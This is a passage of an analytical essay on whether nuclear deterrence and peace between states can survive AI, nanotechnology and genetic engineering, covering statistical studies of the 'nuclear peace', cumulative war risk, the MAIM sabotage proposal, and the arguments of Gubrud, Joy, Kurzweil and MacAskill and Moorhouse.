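An attack that is 95 percent effective has no hope of preventing retaliation. At 99 percent it is a terrible gamble, but a desperate government might consider it, and at 99.9 percent it would probably succeed. In practice, warheads do not survive or perish independently, because one submarine carries many of them and an attacker who misses it spares them all. Missile defences also change the figures. A defence that stopped four out of five incoming warheads would let through two if ten were launched, but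 on average fewer than one if two were launched.

A state whose weapons become easier to find can respond by building more of them. In 2022 the US Defense Department forecast that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, and an attack that destroyed 99 percent of those would still leave 15. A state can also keep its missiles moving, hide them, or send more of them to sea. But these measures are a form of competition, which the theory held to be unnecessary. They also take years, which could matter if the means of finding weapons improved quickly.

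### Whether nuclear weapons have reduced war

Deterrence theorists credit nuclear weapons with the long peace between the great powers. Researchers have tested this by comparing pairs of states year by year to see whether war was rarer when both had nuclear weapons, after allowing for other influences.

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and war were more likely when only one did. He also found signs that nuclear states take more risks in small disputes, perhaps because they feel protected from large ones.

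Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods they considered more appropriate and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, and no more or less prone to minor clashes. Earlier work had implied that nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. When a group contains no wars, common regression methods cannot produce a finite estimate, and software can report an enormous number instead. A figure like 2.7 million probably reflects this problem more than the power of deterrence. In a 2013 post for the London School of Economics (LSE), Bell and Miller wrote that the work had shown them the need for open data and methods, because policymakers often lack the training to judge such statistics.

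There are very few cases to learn from. Morris, in a monograph for the US Army's Command and General Staff College, counts only two direct conflicts between nuclear powers: the Soviet-Chinese border fighting of 1969 and the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999. A researcher who leaves out Kargil may find no wars between nuclear states. Because the group is so small, including that one war can greatly reduce the apparent effect of nuclear deterrence.

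Luck is also hard to rule out. Suppose, for illustration, that hostile pairs of nuclear states have faced each other for a combined 200 years, and that without nuclear weapons each pair would have had a 1 percent chance of war in any year. There would still have been a 13 percent chance of no war. By the usual standards of statistics, a peaceful record would not show that nuclear weapons had any effect.

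American alliances, growing trade and memories of two world wars might each also have discouraged war between great powers, and the political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the postwar peace. But governments with dangerous enemies have the strongest reasons to build nuclear weapons, so pairs of nuclear-armed states may have been unusually hostile before they got the weapons. A test that doesn't account for this would understate how much the weapons reduce conflict.

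Two later tests look beyond war between nuclear states. Bell and Miller had found more low-level conflict when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, which suggests that the weapons make states bolder. Suh (2022), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, objected that they had treated very different pairs of states as alike. When he allowed for the differences, the evidence of boldness weakened, but he found robust evidence that other states start fewer military disputes with a nuclear-armed state. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts to the data and found them significantly more common between nuclear states. Some of the rivalry that might once have led to direct war may therefore have led to fighting in other countries instead.

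Even a single case can be hard to interpret, as India and Pakistan show. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war between them since their nuclear tests of 1998. But they fought at Kargil a year after the tests and had further military crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, and India used more force in the last three. One can describe this as 28 years of successful deterrence or as a series of increasingly dangerous fights.

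Overall, the statistics are consistent with nuclear deterrence having moderately reduced major war, but also with it having had no effect. The theory's logic gives more reason to believe in deterrence than the statistics do.

### Why nuclear rivals went on competing

The four books that Avey reviews all begin with the puzzle of why, if nuclear weapons had made competition pointless, the superpowers spent decades improving missiles, tracking submarines and courting allies. Brendan Green, who studied declassified records from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations, attributes this competition more to sound political and strategic reasons than to confusion or bureaucratic self-interest.

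Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* that the stalemate has never been secure. Nuclear forces have been easier to destroy at some times than at others, and Lieber and Press think better accuracy, sensors, data processing and AI are making them easier to destroy now. They also say that a small arsenal frightens a stronger opponent in peacetime but becomes an urgent target in a war, because the opponent wants to remove the danger and has some hope of doing so.

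Mark Bell, who co-wrote the statistical study, and Francis Gavin emphasise the political uses of nuclear weapons. Bell thinks greater security lets a state pursue ambitions it already had. Gavin thinks the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons largely because they would let other states resist it. Both explanations fit the view that politics comes first, but they give less reason to expect peace than its supporters might like.

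Theorists have also long known of a "stability-instability paradox". The strategist Glenn Snyder observed that if neither side can disarm the other, and both know it, they may feel freer to start a conventional war or even to use a few nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) supports this idea with a model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when one side or both would be tempted to strike first with nuclear weapons. A technology that exposed second-strike forces might therefore make wars between nuclear states rarer, but far worse if they did break out.

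In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram finds another reason for nuclear states to keep arming. Conventional forces affect both the balance of power and how long a war lasts, and a longer war leaves more time for an accidental nuclear exchange. In his formal model, accounting for that danger can increase the conventional forces a state needs for deterrence.

In *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, d'Ambruoso (2021) defends the theory against its critics, arguing that it still explains much of what nuclear states do. Because officials dare not fight a nuclear war, they can only imagine one, which makes beliefs and symbols more important. This might explain why governments competed for advantages that would have meant little in an actual war.

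The critics concede that nuclear weapons make major war less likely. Avey points out that their own arguments make this concession hard to justify. If one side can hope to win, and leaders believe that small advantages matter, it is not obvious what restrains them. He answers that they fear unintended escalation. A government may doubt that its rival would deliberately choose nuclear war and still fear that a conventional war would escalate out of control. He also thinks the pressure to compete is much weaker for some nuclear states than for others.

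These criticisms weaken the deterrence view but do not refute it. Waltz and Jervis thought that once two states could destroy each other, neither could easily escape that condition. If Lieber, Press and Green are right, states have to work to preserve it as technology changes, and they might fail. Supporters of deterrence would then have to show that second-strike forces will survive a new technology before dismissing it as irrelevant to peace, and that takes evidence about AI and sensors as well as theory.

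### A small risk repeated for a century

Waltz wrote that the chance of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". Rendall points out that even if the theory is right, a small yearly risk adds up to a large one if it lasts long enough.

Rendall considers 1 percent a year a reasonable guess for the risk of war during the Cold War, with much higher risks at moments such as the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and one in two. At 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding war for n years is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below one half after 69 years and to about 37 percent after a century. The chance of at least one war in a century is therefore about 63 percent.

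Waltz mocked such calculations, recalling that in 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow had called it a statistical fact that someone would use nuclear weapons within ten years. Rendall replies that a few decades of peace are too short to reveal the true risk, and the arithmetic supports him. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 1 percent, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years from the first Soviet test in 1949 to 2026 would be 46 percent. If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent, the chance would be 93 percent. The peaceful record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

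His conclusion depends on the risk not falling steadily, as he acknowledges. If the annual risk began at 1 percent and halved every 25 years, the chance of war over the whole of the future would be about 31 percent, which is grim but not a near certainty. The crucial disagreement is therefore about whether international politics can improve permanently. Rendall points out that many defenders of nuclear deterrence, including Waltz, think it can't, and that on their own assumptions they are making themselves safer by endangering later generations.

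Like Miles, he fears rearmament in wartime and does not recommend abolishing nuclear weapons under present conditions. He recommends deep cuts instead, so that an eventual war would do less damage. Critics of the theory would point out that a force of 200 warheads is much easier to eliminate than one of several thousand, so the cuts might also make a first strike more tempting.

By the same arithmetic, a new technology could weaken peace without an obvious crisis. If it raised the yearly risk of nuclear war from 0.5 to 1 percent, nobody would notice the difference within a decade. Over a century, the chance of war would rise from 39 to 63 percent.

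### Who gains the advantage

The American political scientist Matthew Kroenig thinks analysts spend too much time on what weapons can do and too little on the states that own them. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021), he complains that many studies imagine two identical states with no history and ask whether a new weapon would tempt either to strike. He argues that real states mostly use new technology to pursue aims they already had.

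Kroenig argues that the United States and its allies want to preserve the existing international order, while Russia and China want to change it. He therefore expects an American lead in AI or hypersonic missiles to strengthen the present peace. A Russian or Chinese lead would be dangerous, mainly because it might encourage an attack on a vulnerable American ally, which would force the United States to abandon the ally or fight a nuclear power. He notes that the Soviet Union initiated 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents. After the Cold War, when the United States was far ahead, it did not attack any nuclear-armed great power.

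Kroenig also questions the usual account of how technology causes nuclear war, in which a state uses its weapons first because it fears losing them. A frightened government has other choices, such as making concessions or dispersing its forces, and nuclear war is the worst of them. He does not think that equality between rivals keeps the peace either. When two sides are evenly matched, each can believe that it would win, which is the problem of private information that Fearon described. Kroenig cites evidence that wars are more common between equals, and he disagrees with theorists who see safety in mutual vulnerability.

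The war in Ukraine supports part of his case. Russia began the largest European war since 1945 with mostly familiar weapons and for reasons that had little to do with a technological breakthrough, so anyone studying only new weapons in 2021 would have missed the main danger.

Kroenig's division of states into defenders and challengers is weaker. Russia regards the spread of American alliances to its borders as the real change to the old order, so it can see itself as a defender. Avey describes this ambiguity as a recurring problem in nuclear crises, and it affects how many crises each side is counted as starting. Kroenig's argument also requires Russia and China to trust American intentions. They have to plan for future American governments too, and intentions can change much faster than a technological lead. If they respond to that lead with larger or more hastily managed arsenals, it could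 increase the danger even if America's intentions are peaceful. Kroenig's advice that America and its allies should stay ahead and deny destabilising technology to their rivals might strengthen the peace, but the rivals wouldn't sign an agreement based on it.

### Advanced AI as a familiar kind of technology

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be revolutionary in the way nuclear weapons were. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. In her view, it would be an information technology, like the internet, radio or automation. It would have military effects only through the weapons or infrastructure that people connected to it, and it would add to existing dangers without replacing them. She thinks past comparisons of information technologies to nuclear weapons were also misleading.

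If Dumbacher is right, there is less reason to fear that AGI will suddenly overturn the military balance, but also less reason to hope for treaties about it. She observes that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons all led to binding treaties, while technologies that are not destructive in themselves have had much looser arrangements. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, coordinates the use of radio frequencies, and UN expert groups have given non-binding advice on cyberwar. No international agreement restricts automation, although armed forces have used it since the Second World War.

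The comparison is more useful as a guide to diplomacy than to military effects. The strongest fears about AI concern systems that could invent other weapons, whereas radio and computers do not conduct research. Dumbacher herself expects trouble from using AI with existing weapons. If nuclear powers used AI to interpret early-warning data, for example, officials might not understand why it reported an attack.

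Some scholars accept that AGI would be powerful but disagree about whether a fast race towards it would be dangerous. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) debate the point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection published by RAND. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks a fast race might be safer than a slow one. She builds on what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened. The dilemma is worse when neither can tell what the other can do. She notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when they were still very uncertain about each other.

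She argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, because governments know that something important is coming but can only guess how close their rivals are. A shorter period would give them less time to guess wrongly. Once it arrives, AGI might help by simulating how a blockade or a set of sanctions would look to the other side and warning leaders about consequences they had overlooked. Rivals could run separate systems but agree on how to test them.

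Kreps's argument depends heavily on the assumption that governments could follow each other's progress through published evaluations, computing use and similar signs. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and competitors who cut corners may also be reluctant to be open. Slow and transparent development could remove the uncertainty as well. A shared forecast also would not prevent a war that both sides understood perfectly, as happens between A and B.

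James Fearon's account of the commitment problem supports the erosion argument, but his chapter on AGI supports the deterrence view. He argues that no government could rely on AGI to destroy all of a careful opponent's nuclear weapons or to stop every missile. The government could not rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the opponent could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, c stays high and no lead in AI would make it safe to invade a nuclear power. He is more worried that individuals and small groups will gain access to weapons of mass destruction.

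In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND also worries that a government might attack because it wrongly believed its rival had made a breakthrough. Deterrence theorists can't easily dismiss this worry, since deterrence also depends on what governments believe.

### Threatening to sabotage a bid for AI dominance

If no promise about AI is believable, states might deter each other from using it to seek dominance. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt was the chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which states sabotage any rival project that threatens to give one country control of the world through superintelligence. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the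 usual term for the nuclear stalemate.

The reasoning has three steps:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons so much better than everyone else's that it could dominate them and even escape nuclear retaliation.
2. Its rivals know this, so they watch its AI projects and prepare to stop them.
3. Each state, knowing that its rivals can stop it, has a reason not to make the attempt.

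Sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to cyberattacks, and end with missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree on this ladder of escalation in advance, so that a small attack serves as a warning. They would also put data centres far from cities and develop ways to check what the centres are doing. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next.

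Despite its name, the scheme works differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it has happened, while a state practising MAIM would act before its rival had attacked anyone. It therefore has to know what the rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons to think that it often won't:

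- Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms may matter as much. American officials were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed far less computing power than its American competitors.
- A breakthrough might come too quickly for an intelligence agency to detect it and for a government to respond.
- Many laboratories do the research, some of them at several sites.
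- The spying that MAIM requires could itself provoke a crisis, since an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it too.

The Modern War Institute at West Point likewise warns that great powers may not recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that an agency would detect this nine times out of ten. Suppose also that the agency would raise a false alarm in one out of ten years when the rival was not close. These figures are invented but generous to the agency, and about two out of three alarms would still be false. A government that acted on every alarm would usually be attacking a harmless project, but if it waited for certainty it might act too late.

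In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the dangers Arnold describes would exist in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. States would spy on each other and consider sabotage in any case, so warnings, agreed limits and inspections are better than improvisation. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The largest data centres also cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily hide them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think limits must be exact either, since countries have deterred major cyberattacks without saying precisely what would bring retaliation.

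This is a good answer to anyone who thinks there would be no sabotage without MAIM, but it is less convincing as a claim that the threats would work. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state loses its project whether it gives it up voluntarily or has a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. This overlooks the expense of trying, but if success would be worth a hundred times that expense, the state should go ahead unless sabotage would stop it at least 99 times in 100. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether saboteurs could reliably deny progress, and also criticises the proposed limits as unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that repeated attacks and heavier defences would make trying more expensive, and that escalation would not have to stop at the data centre, although the more they rely on escalation, the closer they come to threatening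 a war.

MAIM may also conflict with existing peace agreements. Training an AI model is hardly an armed attack, so the UN Charter's self-defence exception would not obviously cover a strike to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could come to regard a bid for dominance as an act of war, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. If governments accepted that reasoning, a missile strike on a rival's data centre might prevent a larger war, but it would weaken the general ban on the use of force.

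## The view that AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology endanger peace as a set

MAIM concerns only AI. An older argument holds that AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together endanger peace more than any of them would alone. Its supporters disagree about which technologies belong in the set and what to fear from them. Some write about war between great powers, others about a lone murderer with a laboratory. Few discuss peace treaties, so their arguments apply to peace agreements mostly through the balance of power those agreements assume.

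### Arsenals that build themselves

In the 1990s the Pentagon expected precision weapons, sensors and computer networks to keep the United States ahead of every rival. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Gubrud argued that a far larger revolution might follow. He thought that molecular manufacturing, or any arms industry that advanced AI could run without human workers, would break the stalemate that nuclear weapons had produced. Two rivals of roughly equal strength would then find it dangerous to wait.

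Gubrud borrows two ideas from Cold War strategists. An arms race is stable if neither side can gain much by building faster than the other, and a crisis is stable if neither can gain much by moving first. He argues that machines that can copy themselves would make both arms races and crises unstable.

Suppose two countries each make 1,000 warheads a year and one starts a year late. After two years the latecomer has half as many as its rival, but after ten years it has nine tenths as many, so the late start matters less and less. But self-copying machines double their numbers in each generation, so a country that starts one generation late stays at half its rival's strength for as long as both keep growing. Gubrud thinks an advanced system might copy itself in about fifteen minutes. An hour's delay would then put the latecomer four generations behind and leave it outnumbered sixteen to one,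 and he thinks a lead of only a few to one might guarantee a successful surprise attack.

The lead would also be brief. Growth slows when a country runs out of accessible matter and energy, and a latecomer with similar resources would reach the same limit soon afterwards. Like state A, the leader would face a decline in its relative power, but the shift would take hours. If A's chance of winning fell from 95 to 50 percent, it would fight as long as the cost of war, c, was below 0.4.

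Rivals also could not judge each other's strength by counting weapons. A country with self-copying machines and no missiles might be days away from having an enormous arsenal, which Gubrud calls "virtual". Other forces might be secret, or so new that nobody had tested them in battle. A government that did not know what might attack its forces could hardly trust them to survive. Gubrud also doubts that countries would leave this capacity to build weapons unused for long, because each cautious increase by one country would lead others to respond.

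Warning times would also shrink. The two sides' forces would mingle at sea and in space, and swarms of small sensors would find anything as large as a missile submarine. If a given volume of sea held a thousand times as many devices, the typical distance between neighbours would fall to a tenth, and a weapon moving at the same speed would reach its nearest enemy in a tenth of the time. An attacker that struck everywhere at once could destroy much of the opposing force before that force responded.

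Gubrud doubts that diplomats could keep up with molecular manufacturing. He points to the thirteen years between the first Soviet nuclear test and the Cuban missile crisis, when missiles cut the warning of an attack to minutes and both sides prepared to strike first if war seemed certain. After the crisis, the rivals largely accepted that neither could win. He expects molecular manufacturing to bring one upheaval after another, each before governments have adjusted to the last. Political relations could also worsen, he argues, because if each country could make what it needed from local materials, trade would shrink, and with it countries' shared interest in order. The new machines would also open the oceans, Antarctica and space to rival claims.

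His treatment of nuclear deterrence is less convincing. A likely nuclear reply puts c far above 0.4, so he has to explain why deterrence would fail. He suggests that advanced nanotechnology could dig deep shelters for whole populations, mass-produce interceptors, and send insect-sized devices to disable an enemy's weapons before a war. But he concedes that nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until these systems were very refined. He also concedes that a threatened state could build more warheads, perhaps hundreds of thousands, and that no country is likely to get far enough ahead to disarm the rest. His conclusion that "deterrence will become obsolete" claims more than his argument supports. His argument is stronger for the oceans and space, where a commander might hope to keep a war limited.

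Gubrud includes AI and nanotechnology among the threats to peace but leaves out genetic engineering. He dismisses a germ engineered to kill people with particular genes, because it would endanger its makers and do nothing against an enemy whose machines fight without people. He thinks AI alone could cause most of the same trouble as nanotechnology, since a fully automated arms industry could in principle reproduce itself, though more slowly than molecular machines. He considers the worst case to be both arriving together, because AI could speed up the design of nanotechnology, and nanotechnology could be used to build far more powerful AI. Like the one-worldists Deudney describes, he concludes that states will ultimately need a common security system.

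### Knowledge as the only scarce ingredient

Three years later, Joy added genetic engineering to the set and shifted attention from armies to individuals. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials, large facilities and information that governments guard closely. Joy argued that small groups could use genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) with "knowledge alone", and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments can restrict access to uranium more easily than they can stop people from copying information.

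Self-replication would multiply the harm, because an engineered germ or self-copying machine may keep spreading after its maker loses control of it. Joy therefore worried about accidents as well as attacks. One of his examples is the "White Plague", from a novel in which a molecular biologist releases a selective disease to avenge his murdered family. Another is "gray goo", nanomachines that consume the living world as they copy themselves, perhaps after a simple laboratory accident.

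He also pointed out that governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing GNR for profit and had no reason to publicise the dangers. This makes it harder to separate military research from other research, and a ban on a weapon would also affect ordinary industry.

Joy rejected the idea of relying on defences. Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of molecular manufacturing, had proposed a shield of protective nanomachines that would work like an immune system. Joy replied that the shield might attack the living world, much as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He thought the greatest risk was perhaps an arms race over GNR, because it would be hard to end.

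His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He argued that the weapons would take an enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so American research would have helped the country's enemies. This reasoning applies to any weapon that depends mainly on knowledge. But the precedent also shows how little one country's restraint may achieve, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States also still had nuclear weapons and gave up no important civilian industry, so it lost far less than it would by giving up AI.

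### Narrower limits, and the "GNR problem"

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers but not about the remedy. He argued that nobody could simply cancel nanotechnology, because it results from a general trend towards smaller devices, which countless separate projects pursue for different reasons. In his view, a country that gave it up would ruin its economy, and the work would continue in secret among less responsible people, including terrorists. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), by the futurist Max More, likewise called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic.

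Kurzweil would give up only specific designs, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also favours a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own copying instructions. In the "Broadcast Architecture", designed by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to get these instructions from a secure central server, which could be used to withhold them. Living cells can't work this way, because they carry their own DNA. Kurzweil thinks nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in this respect, although he adds that nanomachines might be stronger and more intelligent than anything made of protein.

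Merkle's design would help against accidents, but not against the arms race that Gubrud describes, because a government racing to build weapons would want this kind of control over its machines. Kurzweil also finds reassurance in the record of computer viruses, whose damage he puts at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers. The comparison is weak because people can repair software and restore lost files from a copy, but cannot bring back people killed in an epidemic. He answers that deadlier threats would bring a much more intense response, which is probably true, but the response would still have to come in time.

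The mathematician John Casti makes the most concise case for grouping these technologies, which he calls the "GNR problem", in a chapter that Dengg (2018) reprinted in *Tomorrow's Technology* for Austria's National Defence Academy. He observes that people have to build a new bomb for every explosion, whereas engineered organisms, nanomachines and robots could produce their own successors. He fears that one of them might displace humans as the dominant species. But such a threat would set all of humanity against its own creations. It is unclear why it would turn states against each other, and it might even give them a reason to cooperate.

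### A century of inventions in a decade

More recent work treats AI as the cause of the other dangers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. History would follow the same course if everything accelerated equally, but people would still think, talk and learn at their usual speed. They compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty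 minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect dangerous inventions that include new pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, much larger nuclear arsenals, and atomically precise manufacturing, their term for molecular manufacturing. They fear that such inventions could tempt a state with effective missile defences to strike first, or could lead to preventive war. They also suggest that states might one day help peace agreements hold by programming automated armies to obey a treaty in a way that others could verify. This would ease the commitment problem if it worked.

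These writers make four separate claims, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject others:

1. AI will speed up genetic engineering and nanotechnology.
2. Production will escape the limits that labour and materials now set.
3. Small groups will gain means of destruction that only states used to have.
4. Several shocks will arrive together.

### AI as a source of other inventions

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on a model that economists use for research:

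growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

S is the amount of research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 reflects that extra researchers tend to duplicate each other's work, and the power of 2.4 reflects how much harder discoveries become once people have made the easy ones. For technology to advance ten times as fast, S must first jump to about 21.5 times its present level, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40 percent a year to offset the growing difficulty, which makes it 29 times larger over ten years, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

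This calculation overstates the margin because it treats research as pure thought. If equipment and physical work count for 30 percent of the research effort and do not grow at all, the first jump has to be about 80-fold and the later growth 57 percent a year. The total increase then has to be roughly 7,400-fold, which is still far below ten million.

The need to run experiments one after another is a more serious obstacle. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which extra researchers soon have little to do but wait for results. Even a ten-million-fold increase in researchers then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, before accounting for discoveries getting harder to make, and they admit that their case "no longer seems clear". They still think the faster outcome is more likely than not, because AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations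 and choose the rest very carefully.

How much AI speeds up the other two technologies therefore depends on how much of their work is thinking. In biology, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, produced in one year what MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate would have taken experimenters 80 years. But to develop a medicine or a weapon, somebody still has to make the substance and test it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect computational biology to advance much faster than drug development. Weapon makers could skip the long safety trials that slow down medicine, so this comparison may understate the danger. For molecular manufacturing, AI could search through designs, but it could not make the machines feasible if chemistry ruled them out.

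Nanotechnology and genetic engineering could also advance other technologies in the set. Joy expected molecular electronics to supply the computing power for intelligent robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse think synthetic biology might lead to atomically precise manufacturing, because cells already build proteins molecule by molecule.

They cite the economists Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira among the sceptics, but answer that the three mostly model AI that cannot replace human researchers. Dumbacher's comparison of AGI with radio and the internet has the same weakness.

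### Factories that build factories

Production can grow far beyond its present limits only if machines do almost all the work, from mining to repairing one another. If people still have to do 10 percent of the work and their number stays the same, output can rise at most tenfold, however many machines there are. If they have to do 1 percent, the limit is a hundredfold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think companies would close this gap because doing so would be profitable. In their example, a robot costs $100,000 and works five times the hours of an employee who earns $50,000. After $25,000 in running costs, its work is worth $225,000 a year, so it pays for itself in less than six months. The calculation assumes that the robot can do everything the employee does, which is the point in dispute. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect materials to be less of a problem than labour, because the Earth still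 has large reserves of common metals and people produce energy equal to only about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

How dangerous this would be depends on speed. If output doubles in each generation, as Gubrud assumes, a country that starts two generations late is outnumbered four to one. The delay that produces this gap varies enormously:

| What is doubling | Time to double | Delay that leaves a rival outnumbered four to one |
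|---|---|---|
| Gubrud's fast molecular machines | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Fruit flies, a biological comparison in MacAskill and Moorhouse | about a week | about 2 weeks |
| Robots that earn the price of their replacements | about 6 months | about a year |
| Automated factories at present building speeds | about 2.5 years | about 5 years |

No government could respond within half an hour. Five years would give one time to join the race or negotiate, since the Soviet Union took less than that to test a bomb after Hiroshima. Gubrud's fear of a sudden contest therefore depends on the fastest rates, which only molecular manufacturing seems likely to reach.

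Slower growth could still cause a different kind of war. If two rivals started with equal industry, and one's doubled every two and a half years while the other's doubled every five, the first would have four times as much industry after ten years. The slower-growing rival could foresee this large and lasting shift and might consider preventive war. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that authoritarian states might grow faster than democracies because they can reinvest more of what they produce.

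Some weapons would need very little of this industry. If drones measured 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres, one for every person alive would fill about 260,000 cubic metres, roughly the volume of a large aircraft hangar. Delivering the drones would be much harder than storing them, but the example shows how small a destructive force might become.

The main reason to doubt the claim is Dumbacher's point that automation is nothing new to armed forces. A defender of the claim can reply that people have always been the bottleneck. The past is therefore a poor guide to an economy without that bottleneck, but for the same reason, nobody has yet seen such an economy.

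### Weapons for small groups

Joy's claim about individuals holds only if they can work from written knowledge without years of laboratory practice, buy the equipment easily and find a way to test what they make. Altmann doubts that terrorists could meet these conditions for most advanced weapons, because they have limited money, few scientists and few places to test, and the police are looking for them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but it tried and failed to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed more than a dozen people.

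Altmann also sees a trend in the other direction. DNA synthesizers and 3-D printers are small, cheap machines that can make many different things, depending on their software. Companies that sell DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, but they can't screen what people make with their own synthesizers. The main hurdle would then be getting the software or design for something destructive. AI could make the greatest difference here, if it supplied the expertise that a group like Aum lacked.

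The connection with peace between states is less direct. A government can promise how its army will behave, but not how every laboratory on its territory will. After an anonymous attack, the victim might blame a rival state and retaliate. Small groups could start a catastrophe without revolutionary weapons if governments were ready to fight, as in 1914, when a few assassins with pistols and bombs gave Austria-Hungary its pretext for war against Serbia.

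Rival governments also share an interest in keeping such weapons from everyone else. Altmann argues that agreements among states would help even though terrorists cannot join them, because many advanced weapons would begin in state programmes and reach terrorists through the black market. This applies less to the weapons Joy feared most, which people can make from civilian equipment. Joy's claim gives a good reason to expect more mass murders, but a weaker one to expect peace agreements between states to fail.

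### Several shocks at once

A government that can handle one new weapon at a time may be unable to handle three at once. If three revolutionary weapons appear at random times within a century, and states need five years to agree on rules for each, the chance that at least two appear within five years of each other is 27 percent. If all three appear within a decade, an overlap is practically certain. If negotiations also became ten times faster, the chance would return to 27 percent. The claim therefore depends on technology accelerating more than diplomacy does, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

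The view also depends on the inventions arriving within the same short period. In Kurzweil's summary of Joy's fears, engineered pathogens come first, then self-copying nanomachines, which he thought in 2000 were probably more than two decades away, and finally robots as intelligent as people. The inventor Danny Hillis told Joy that people would merge with machines gradually and get used to the changes. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who study how people use technology, accused Joy of tunnel vision for overlooking the social forces that shape what happens to an invention. Public opposition, regulation and poor sales can delay one technology while another advances quickly.

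Overlapping shocks would not always make war more likely. The same burst of research could also produce defences, such as ultraviolet lamps that kill germs indoors. If one country led in drones while its rival led in missile defence, both might be unsure which of them was gaining overall. This uncertainty could weaken the motive for early war that Bas and Coe describe, but each side could also conclude that it was falling behind.

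### Whether the three belong in one theory

Many people will object that these technologies differ too much for one theory to cover them. Leading AI systems need expensive chips and large data centres. Genetic engineering uses living organisms and is practised in thousands of ordinary laboratories. Molecular manufacturing is still a proposal. The technologies also threaten different things, which is why Gubrud left germs out of his set when he was thinking about armies, and Joy, whose concern was murderers, put them near the top. A theory broad enough to include all three might amount to little more than the claim that powerful technologies can be dangerous.

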